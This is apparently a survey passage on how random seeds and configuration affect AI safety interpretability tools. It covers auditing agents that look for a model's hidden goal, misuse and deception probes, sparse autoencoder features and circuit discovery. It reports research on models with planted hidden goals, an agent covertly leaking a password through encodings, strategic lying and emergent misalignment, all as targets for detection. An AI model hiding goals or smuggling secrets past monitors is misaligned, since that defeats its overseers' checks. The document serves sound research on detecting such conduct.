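Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an attempt to automate this step. An earlier investigator agent found a model's hidden goal in 13% of runs, partly because it tended to get stuck on early hypotheses. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%. This is roughly the rate expected from running the earlier agent four times and always recognising the right answer, since four independent runs at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time.

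Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for behaviours they had not planted. In 20.3% of the transcripts, the target had invented the user's next message. They traced this to faulty examples in one type of training, corrected the data, retrained the affected models and ran all the experiments again.

The main findings held in the new experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues had first reported a success rate of about 37% with chat alone, close to the later 35.5%. They had also reported that a tool that describes a model's activations in words raised the success rate from 0% to 88% for opposition to AI regulation, in a type of model that the error had not affected. In the new experiments, the tool raised it from 1 of 16 runs to 14 of 16. This wasn't an exact repetition, because the two versions describe different rules for when the agent stops.

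The search had also flagged other unexpected behaviours, each of which might have looked like a discovery in a single audit. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the models the same kinds of prompts again and collected about 17,000 new answers, the behaviours reappeared less than 1% of the time. The researchers concluded that the behaviours were probably rare accidents of sampling, not lasting side effects of the training. That may be enough reason to ignore a mild oddity, but a dangerous action that occurs in 0.5% of conversations would still occur about 5,000 times in a million conversations.

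## Misuse and deception probes trained from different random seeds

Two probes trained on the same examples from different seeds can disagree about a transcript, even though each probe always gives the same activations the same score. This disagreement is run noise, so a larger test set doesn't average it out.

### Where the seed enters

To train a probe, researchers run the target model on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and record the activations at one layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, a common way to train one, converts this sum into a probability. Training starts from initial weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the probe is confidently wrong.

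The seed can set the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and the split between training and held-out data.

The loss in logistic regression is convex, so training cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best. Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights, which gives the loss exactly one minimum. Training that runs long enough reaches it, whatever the initial weights and the order of the examples. Without the penalty, the loss may have no minimum. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so some set of weights can often separate a few hundred training examples perfectly, and doubling those weights lowers the loss further. In that case, the final probe depends on where training starts and when it stops.

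A non-linear probe has one or more layers between the activations and the score. Its loss can have many low points, and training from different initial weights can end at different ones.

A new data split can change even a regularised logistic regression, because different training examples move the minimum of the loss. In general machine learning tests, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that the initial weights contributed much less variance than the data split. Studies of probes often change both at once. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), for example, a single seed sets the split and the initial weights in each repetition, so the spread in results combines the two effects. Researchers can separate two sources of variance by giving each its own seed and running every combination, as *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*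 (2020) did for initial weights and data order.

Linear probes can be very stable even when the seed changes both the initial weights and the held-out data. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) refitted a linear probe on models of the board game Othello with six to ten such seeds, and the probe's main score moved by at most 0.0007.

### One hundred seeds for each Gemini probe

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyber attacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt. Google drew on the results when it deployed misuse probes in Gemini.

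The researchers trained each probe architecture from 100 random seeds. Every training step used all the training examples, so the seeds differed in initial weights but not data order. For each architecture, they kept the seed with the lowest loss on a separate validation set and reported that seed's loss on test data.

The validation and test losses are weighted averages of three error rates. The false alarm rate on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, the rate of missed attacks has a weight of 5, and the false alarm rate on harmless cybersecurity questions has a weight of 2. A test loss of 0.025 therefore means a weighted error rate of 2.5%.

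The table shows five of the ten architectures. An attention probe learns which tokens should count most. The rolling version does this within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

| Architecture | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention probe | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Attention probe | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Larger rolling probe, scored by its highest tokens | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
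| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |

Across all ten architectures, choosing the seed on validation data cut the test loss by an average of 0.008 compared with the median seed. Two unstable architectures account for most of that average, and the median reduction was only 0.003. For the last architecture in the table, choosing the seed this way slightly increased the test loss.

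The choice of architecture had a larger effect than the choice of seed. Kramár and colleagues compare a loss of 0.025 for the best architecture with 0.064 for the averaged linear probe. They describe both as results for median seeds, but 0.025 comes from a chosen seed. The lowest median is 0.027, which narrows the gap only slightly. They also say the gap is over 13 times as large as the gain from choosing a seed, which is true of the median gain, but it is about five times the average gain.

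The averaged linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, while the rolling attention probe missed 3%. The linear probe missed so many because a short harmful request has little effect on an average over a prompt of up to a million tokens. Choosing the best of 100 seeds can't fix this, and even that seed had a test loss of 0.061.

The two linear probes are trained the same way and differ only in how they combine the token scores afterwards. The best seed on test data beat the median by 0.003 when the scores were averaged and by 0.037 when the probe used their highest moving average. A maximum depends on the most extreme stretch of a prompt, so small differences in the weights probably affect it more than they affect an average.

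### Comparing best-of-100 procedures

Kramár and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate how often one architecture would have a lower test loss than another if someone trained 100 new seeds of each and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. For each architecture, they drew 100 seeds with replacement from the original 100, found the drawn seed with the lowest validation loss and looked up its test loss. They repeated this many times to get a distribution of test losses for each architecture, then used the distributions to calculate how often one architecture beats the other.

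The rolling attention probe beat both linear probes in every resample and the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6%. It was nearly even with two other leading designs, winning 51% of the time against one from AlphaEvolve and 48% of the time against a variant of itself that uses the highest-scoring tokens. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score well. The three designs had test losses between 0.025 and 0.026, and these differences were small compared with the variation between seeds.

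The comparison depends on fewer seeds than it seems to. In a resample of 100, the seed with the lowest validation loss appears at least once, and is therefore selected, with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The second-best seed is selected 23% of the time and the third-best 9%, so three seeds supply about 95% of the results for each architecture. Kramár and colleagues recognised this problem when they computed error bars, where they fitted a smooth distribution to the validation and test losses and drew new pairs from it to avoid repeating the same few seeds.

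The bootstrap also keeps the test prompts and the training data fixed. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, and a different 41 might have produced different probes.

The study's main chart compares probes with Gemini models that classify the same prompts. The probes' error bars include variation between seeds but not the uncertainty from using a finite test set. The error bars for Gemini 2.5 Flash include the test-set uncertainty but not variation between runs, because the researchers ran it once at temperature 0. Neither shows the total uncertainty, so checking whether the error bars overlap is a poor way to tell which classifier is better.

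### What a result for the best seed means

*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) counts choosing a seed on validation data as a safe practice. The result then describes the whole procedure of training 100 probes and keeping one. A developer who copies the architecture but trains a single probe should expect a loss closer to the median seed's. For the larger rolling probe in the table, that means 0.076 instead of 0.045.

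A developer who deploys the chosen probe itself can use its test loss, because the seed was chosen without the test data. However, Kramár and colleagues picked the rolling attention probe for further work after comparing the architectures' test results, so its test loss may be slightly optimistic.

Choosing seeds on the test data would have inflated the results much more, with an average gain over the median seed of 0.021 instead of 0.008. It would also have changed the ranking, since the best attention probe on test data had a loss of 0.018 and the best rolling attention probe had a loss of 0.022.

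The inflation grows with the number of seeds. If test losses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best of 5 seeds is on average 1.2s below the mean, the best of 10 is 1.5s, and the best of 100 is 2.5s. A researcher who compares the best of 100 seeds of a new design with a single seed of an old one can see an apparent improvement even when the two designs are equally good.

If the choice is based on validation data instead, the expected gain is multiplied by the correlation between validation and test losses. The ratio of 0.008 to 0.021 suggests a correlation of very roughly 0.4. It may be this low because the test data included long prompts and jailbreaks and the validation data had neither.

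Automated searches can make the same error. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs and selected which ones to develop based on their validation scores. Kramár and colleagues believe a large early improvement came partly from lucky seeds, and they reduced the problem by running several seeds for each design.

Comparing a single run of each design avoids this selection but is no better. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) explains that one trained model can be significantly better than another even if its training method usually produces worse models. Fixing the seed doesn't help. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) retrained 864 probes with the same seed and got exactly the same accuracies, but notes that this gives no information about other seeds.

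Bethard also warns against comparing designs by varying only the seed, because the other training settings may suit one design better. Of the 85 language processing papers Bethard reviewed, 48 either fixed a single seed or made this kind of comparison.

In a second experiment, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on public classification tasks, such as ethics and news topics, and measured AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The seed that scored best on test data beat the median seed by 0.011 on average, and the best architecture beat the linear probe by 0.109.

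But the linear probe had a median AUROC of only 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute this to training settings tuned for much larger probes. The linear probe also gained more from its best seed than any other architecture did, which suggests that training stopped before it reached the single best solution. AlphaEvolve's designs beat the earlier logistic regression by about 0.03, so against a well-trained linear probe, the gain from architecture is about three times the gain from the best seed, not ten times.

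### A steady AUROC can hide changing verdicts

In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect an AI agent that leaks a password in encoded form, for example through the first letters of its sentences. They trained regularised logistic regression on eight of nine kinds of encoding and tested it on the ninth, holding out each kind in turn.

The reported variation in AUROC across three seeds, at most 0.006, is a standard deviation, not a range. On Mistral 7B, the least stable model, the seeds scored 0.9805, 0.9785 and 0.9675, a range of 0.013. The probes' weights pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 (1 means identical directions), as expected from a method with a single best solution. The kind of encoding affected AUROC far more than the seed did. One Mistral probe scored 0.762 when the agent hid the password by paraphrasing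 a story.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new seed raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but more harmless examples cross a fixed threshold. *TRACE* (2026) trained a safety detector with three seeds, and each seed also changed the data split. On one dataset, AUROC averaged 0.975 with a standard deviation of 0.001, while the false alarm rate averaged 3.5% with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. For a service with a million harmless requests a day, a difference of 1.3 points is 13,000 false alarms a day.

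The false alarm rate of Revankar and colleagues' Mistral probe ranged from 17% to 22% across seeds on 46 harmless tasks, such as explaining an encoding. That is a difference of about two tasks and could easily be chance.

Developers can reduce shifts of this kind by setting the threshold separately for each trained probe, using harmless examples that resemble real traffic.

Verdicts from the same probe can also change, because the target model's activations depend slightly on how a server batches requests and rounds numbers. Khatri tested trained probes under different batch sizes and number formats. When the probes read activations at the end of the prompt, 0.08% of verdicts changed. When they read activations at the 20th generated token, 2.8% changed, although AUROC moved by no more than 0.05 percentage points.

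Most of these flips occurred because the target had generated different text. The flip rate was 12.9% where the text differed and about 0.15% where it appeared to match. Nearly as many flips went one way as the other, as happens when someone reruns a judge. Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam. Safety probes may be more sensitive because they often have to separate harder cases at low false alarm rates.

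### Seeds matter more on unfamiliar data

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Their framework, ProbeDrift, trains probes on data that differ increasingly from the test data. It scores the probes on how well they identify unreliable answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative values for rankings worse than random.

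Most of their results come from one seed. As a check, they trained a small non-linear probe with five seeds and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to science questions.

| Layer | Training data | Original seed | Average of five seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Middle | Other datasets, some with the same task | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
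| Middle | Different tasks only | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Top | Same dataset | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Top | Other datasets, some with the same task | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Top | Different tasks only | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.18 |

With the original seed, the top-layer probe trained on different tasks seems to rank answers in roughly the wrong order, but the five-seed average shows that it has learned nothing useful for this test. The middle layer still works better, but its advantage shrinks from 0.68 to 0.31, with a standard error of about 0.09. When Stacey and colleagues averaged the middle-layer results over three datasets, the standard deviation for different tasks fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

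Two linear probes trained from different seeds can agree on the training data but differ on unfamiliar data. Suppose their weights are w and w + u, and u·x = 0 for the activations x of every training example. The probes then give identical scores on the training data, but their scores differ on activations from a new task that have a component along u. Plain gradient descent without regularisation never changes the weights' component along u, because it doesn't affect any training score, so that component keeps its random initial value. Regularisation shrinks it to zero.

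*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same problem in larger models, where versions trained from different seeds perform almost equally on ordinary tests but differ on stress tests. Probes can also differ greatly in this way. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which also tested probes that detect correct answers, the standard deviation of AUROC across seeds was below 0.02 for ten of eleven models. For two models, it rose to about 0.20 when the researchers trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another.

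Unfamiliar data do not always have this effect. Across most datasets in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of realistic changes in data, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6% on unfamiliar data and 2.0% on familiar data. *WILDS* suggests that training on several kinds of data and choosing models on unfamiliar validation data may help.

A seed check on familiar prompts may greatly understate how much misuse probes vary in use, because attackers have an incentive to write prompts unlike the training data. Training a probe takes little compute, so a developer can train several with different seeds and average their scores, which Bethard considers a safe use of seeds. If the errors from different seeds are independent, averaging five probes cuts the standard deviation of a score by more than half.

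### What the 70.6% figure measures

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found a much larger source of variation in deception probes. To make training examples, they gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements twice, once after a system prompt with an instruction to be honest and once after one with an instruction to be deceptive. They then trained a regularised logistic regression to distinguish the two conditions using the model's activations.

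They trained 2,000 such probes and used analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among the factors they changed. The pair of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

The seed was not one of the factors, so the 70.6% measures sensitivity to configuration and doesn't show how much two identical training runs would differ. The remaining 23.6% doesn't measure seed noise either, because it includes any effect of particular combinations, such as a prompt that works well only with certain facts. Measuring seed noise would have required training several seeds for each combination. With regularised logistic regression, the differences between seeds would probably be small.

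The share of variance a factor explains also depends on how widely the researchers varied it. They tried only three layers, while their prompts covered many kinds of deception and included control pairs about harmless behaviour such as joking. If this analysis included the controls, they would have increased the share that the prompts explain.

The choice of prompts still had a large effect in practice. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard prompts gave an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while prompts about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. No seed effect in the Gemini or MIRAGE studies was as large on the same scale.

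Choosing among prompts raises the same problem as choosing among seeds. When Natarajan and colleagues picked one probe on validation data, the average AUROC over ten datasets rose from 0.689 to 0.721. When they picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the test results, it rose to 0.797, which they present as a ceiling. They tested how repeatable the choice was by splitting each dataset in half at random and picking the best of 16 probes on one half. The same probe did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. The prompts therefore differ in real ways, but more than half the time the probe picked on one half was not the best on the other.

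## Sparse autoencoders: the same data, different features

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It rewrites each of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then read the text on which a direction is most active and give the direction a name, such as "sarcasm" or "deception". They call these directions features, and use them to explain why a model misbehaves or to change what it does.

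As with a non-linear probe, the loss of an SAE has many low points, so two seeds can produce dictionaries with different features.

### How an SAE builds its dictionary

Let h be the list of activations that a model computes at one layer for one token. The encoder turns h into a list z with one number for each feature:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc).

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero and leaves no negative ones. The decoder then computes an approximation of h:

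ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the entries of z are the features' strengths. Training reduces

‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty on z),

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and α sets the weight of the penalty.

A dictionary usually has many more directions than h has dimensions. Without some limit, an SAE could reconstruct h by mixing thousands of features, which would be too many to interpret. One way to limit the number of active features is to use a ReLU for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and add an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the entries of z. The number of active features then varies from token to token, and the penalty makes their strengths systematically too low. The TopK rule instead keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

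In 2024, the random seed seemed to matter little for ordinary SAEs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) found that L1 SAEs trained on GPT-2 with two different seeds learned similar features. A variant trained only to preserve the model's final output learned quite different features with each seed.

### How many features two seeds share

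Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between TopK SAEs. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed for the initial weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. For SAEs with 32,768 features trained on a layer of the much smaller Pythia 160M, the shared portion was 42%.

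The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up:

1. They computed the cosine similarity between every feature in one dictionary and every feature in the other. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
2. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature exactly one partner and makes the average similarity as high as possible. They did this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder directions.
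3. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

A similarity of 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees) is much higher than chance would produce, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

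The percentage still depends on the threshold. For Pythia, the pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average similarity of 0.72, barely above the cut-off, so a stricter threshold would have given a figure below 42%. The matching method matters less, since the percentage hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose matched each feature to its nearest neighbour and allowed several features to have the same match.

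Small dictionaries are much more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrains a dictionary of 15 features from five seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares three larger sizes.

| Source | Features in the dictionary | Matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93.3% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
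| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |

The rows come from different models and matching rules, so only the general trend is meaningful. Paulo and Belrose also varied one setting at a time on Pythia. The overlap fell as they added features or raised k, and rose with longer training.

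They then trained seven more Pythia dictionaries, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new dictionary, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore be much more reproducible than others.

A feature can be easy to describe and still not be reproducible. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. Features that recurred in more dictionaries scored higher on average, but many unmatched ones also scored well. One feature, active on articles and other common words in legal text, scored 0.91 although its similarity to its partner was only 0.27.

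### Stable and unstable features

To measure how reproducible individual features are, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match, meaning a feature whose decoder similarity to the original was at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it has a match in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

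The average feature reappeared about 75% of the time. This is much higher than the 42% for Pythia, but Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder directions and used a different model and a smaller dictionary.

To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, the researchers set some features to zero and measured how well the remaining ones reconstructed the activations. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many of them. Removing the unstable features still harmed reconstruction much less than removing the stable ones. It also harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions much less when the researchers put the reduced reconstruction back into the model.

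Unstable features more often respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable features more often respond to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "no longer". The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones.

These tests measure average effects on ordinary text. A feature that is active only when a model plans to deceive someone could be very important for safety but have almost no effect on the average. Rare features are also the most likely to change with the seed.

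More training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

### Two pairs of axes for one plane

An unstable feature may be one of several equally good ways to describe something real. Suppose part of a model's activity lies in a plane. Dictionary A describes the plane with the directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1). Dictionary B turns these axes by 45 degrees and uses b₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and b₂ = (1, −1)/√2. The activation h = (3, 1) is then

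3a₁ + 1a₂ in dictionary A,

2.83b₁ + 1.41b₂ in dictionary B.

Both sums equal h exactly, and both use two features. If all the activations in the plane lie between the directions of a₁ and b₁, as h does, a TopK rule with k = 2 favors neither dictionary. The random starting weights can then determine which one training produces.

The closest axes in A and B have a similarity of 0.71, so they count as shared at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.75. In four dimensions, two sets of perpendicular axes can differ so much that no axis in one set has a similarity above 0.5 with any axis in the other.

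The choice of axes matters when someone removes a feature. Removing a₁ from h leaves (0, 1), while removing b₁ leaves (1, −1). The model's later layers then receive different inputs, so its behaviour may change in different ways. Removing both features of either dictionary leaves (0, 0).

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a mathematical result of this kind for linear autoencoders, which have no σ. All the best solutions span the same subspace (a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions), and the training procedure determines the axes within it.

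Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They placed 20 of the features in a single plane and gave the other 80 unrestricted directions. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the plane itself matched across seeds much better than chance.

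The unstable features of GPT-2 partly fit this pattern. They occupy fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable features, and a subspace fitted to the unstable features of one dictionary also fits those of the others well. But this subspace is large, with an effective size of about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that some unstable features may have other causes.

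### TopK and ReLU dictionaries

The plane also suggests why an L1 penalty makes dictionaries more stable. For h = (3, 1), the penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 with dictionary A and 2.83 + 1.41 = 4.24 with dictionary B. Two descriptions that are equally good under TopK can have different losses under L1, so the seed has less influence on which dictionary is learned.

Paulo and Belrose found that L1 dictionaries overlapped more than TopK dictionaries on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the difference for one layer and also tested JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduces.

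| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

With about the same number of active features, the L1 dictionary is far more stable than the TopK one but leaves more of the activations unexplained. Better reconstruction doesn't always mean less stability, though. The JumpReLU dictionary in the last row explains as much variance as the TopK dictionary above it, with a third as many unstable features. All these shares depend on the matching threshold, but the SAE types ranked in the same order at every threshold tested.

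Changing how SAEs are trained can raise the share of features that recur across seeds. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for a small language model. Among features still in use, the share that recurred rose from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also eliminated most features, leaving about 1,700 of 16,384 in one comparison. The number of recurring features therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600.

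Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several dictionaries, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and had fewer unstable features.

### "This feature stands for deception"

This claim can mean that the feature is active when the model deceives someone. Researchers can test this with a single dictionary and labelled examples that were not used to name the feature. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tried such examples and found that obvious strategic lies did not activate features labelled as deception or lying.

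The claim can also mean that the model represents deception as one distinct thing. Testing this does require a second dictionary, because another seed might divide the same activity into different features. A convincing feature description is weak evidence here. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and some features still got high description scores, but few of those features reappeared with a new seed.

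### "No such feature was found"

A single dictionary can't show that a model lacks a feature, since the dictionary may have missed it. If a feature appears in 25% of dictionaries, like those in the artificial plane, one dictionary will miss it 75% of the time, five will all miss it 24% of the time, and ten will all miss it 6% of the time. If a feature appears in 5% of dictionaries, 20 will all miss it 36% of the time.

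Training more dictionaries can't completely settle whether the model represents a concept, because it may do so through a combination of features that nobody recognises. If researchers have labelled examples, they can test for the concept more directly with a probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a comparison in which logistic regression on the activations outperformed probes built on SAE features. SAEs are most useful when researchers have no labelled examples to train a probe on, but a failed search is also hardest to interpret in that case.

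### "Removing this feature changes behaviour"

An intervention can support this claim directly, because it tests a direction in the model regardless of how researchers found that direction. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The OpenAI researchers trained one TopK dictionary of 2.1 million features on GPT-4o. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the bad training, then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations.

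"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" kept the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest, named "toxic persona", is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models fine-tuned on bad data. This result would still hold if another sparse autoencoder learned different features.

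Such tests need a comparison with random features, because almost any large change to a model's activations can alter its behaviour. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a chosen feature raised a model's refusal rate on one set of unsafe prompts to 95%, while steering with a random feature reduced refusals to nearly zero.

Broader conclusions from the OpenAI study depend on the dictionary. Four of the ten features concern sarcasm or bad advice and have similar directions, so training with another seed might divide that group differently. It might also produce an important feature that this dictionary lacks. Checking would take a lot of compute, because Wang and colleagues trained the SAE on 136 billion tokens.

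A second dictionary is also needed to show that removing "the same" feature has the same effect whichever SAE supplies it. Li tested this on models that process images in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026). Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from another seed's dictionary, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Across three set-ups, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches.

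Even among pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities were both above 0.7, the pass rates were only 59%, 79% and 89%. So two features can match by the usual standard and still have clearly different effects. Li also found a check that takes less compute. Comparing what the two features add to the activations on the same images correctly predicted whether they passed for about 99% of pairs.

It is hard to find a safety study from 2025 or 2026 that retrained its SAE from several seeds and repeated its main finding. The nearest example is *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which studied models that control robots and trained SAEs from five seeds. It found features with similar patterns of activity over time in every run, but showed only the five most stable features for one robot task. Readers therefore can't tell from this comparison how many of the features in its analysis would reappear with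 a new seed.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, recommends reporting the stability of features across seeds alongside the reconstruction error. Average stability over the whole dictionary would still be weak evidence for a finding that depends on ten features out of 2.1 million. Researchers would need to report whether those ten features reappear with other seeds and whether their counterparts have the same effect on the model.

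## Circuit discovery: how stable is the mechanism that is found

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activity at one layer, while circuit discovery is used to study how components in different layers work together to produce a behaviour. A circuit is a small part of the model that produces the behaviour almost as well as the whole model. If researchers found a circuit for deception, for example, they could try to monitor it or switch it off.

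The common methods for finding circuits involve no random draws once the researcher has chosen the prompts and settings, so rerunning them gives the same circuit, apart from rounding. Most of the variation comes from using different prompts (item noise) or different settings (configuration sensitivity), not from the seed noise that affects probes and sparse autoencoders.

### Patching one connection at a time

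*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) treats a language model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token separately. Each edge carries the output of one node to a later one. The graph of GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers often use for this work, has 32,491 edges.

To find the edges that matter for a task, researchers write pairs of prompts. In a task called Greater-Than, the clean prompt might be "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 41. The corrupted prompt has 1701 in place of 1741, so the model no longer has a reason to avoid low numbers. The researchers then take these steps:

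1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the value that each edge carries.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but replace one edge's value with its saved, corrupted value. This is called activation patching.
3. Measure how much the output changes, for example how much probability moves from correct years to incorrect ones.
4. Average the change over many pairs of prompts, do the same for every edge, and keep the edges with the largest effects.

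The importance score of an edge e is therefore

score(e) = average over prompts of [L(x with e corrupted) − L(x)],

where x is the clean prompt and L is a loss that rises as the model's answer gets worse. Researchers usually rank edges by the size of the score and ignore its sign, because an edge that pushes against the right answer is also part of the mechanism.

To check the circuit, researchers patch all the edges outside it at once. The circuit is faithful if the model still does the task about as well as before.

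### Estimating every edge's effect at once

With 1,000 prompts, patching each edge of GPT-2 small separately would take more than 32 million runs of the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each effect from a gradient:

(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e.

The gradient ∂L/∂e is the rate at which the loss changes as the edge moves away from its clean value. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all edges on one pair of prompts.

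Suppose an edge carries the value 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the gradient of the loss is −0.2. The estimated effect is (1 − 3) × (−0.2) = 0.4. This estimate is right only if the loss changes at a constant rate from 3 to 1. If the curve flattens on the way, the true effect might be 0.2.

Syed and colleagues found errors of this size on a small model that completes programming documentation. The estimates were typically about twice as large as the exact scores and explained only 27% of their variance. Even so, EAP was good at finding the edges that researchers had earlier identified by hand.

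Hanna and colleagues developed a variant of EAP called EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt, so a near-zero gradient at one end matters less. The circuits it found were at least as faithful as those from plain EAP.

### How much the circuit changes with the prompts

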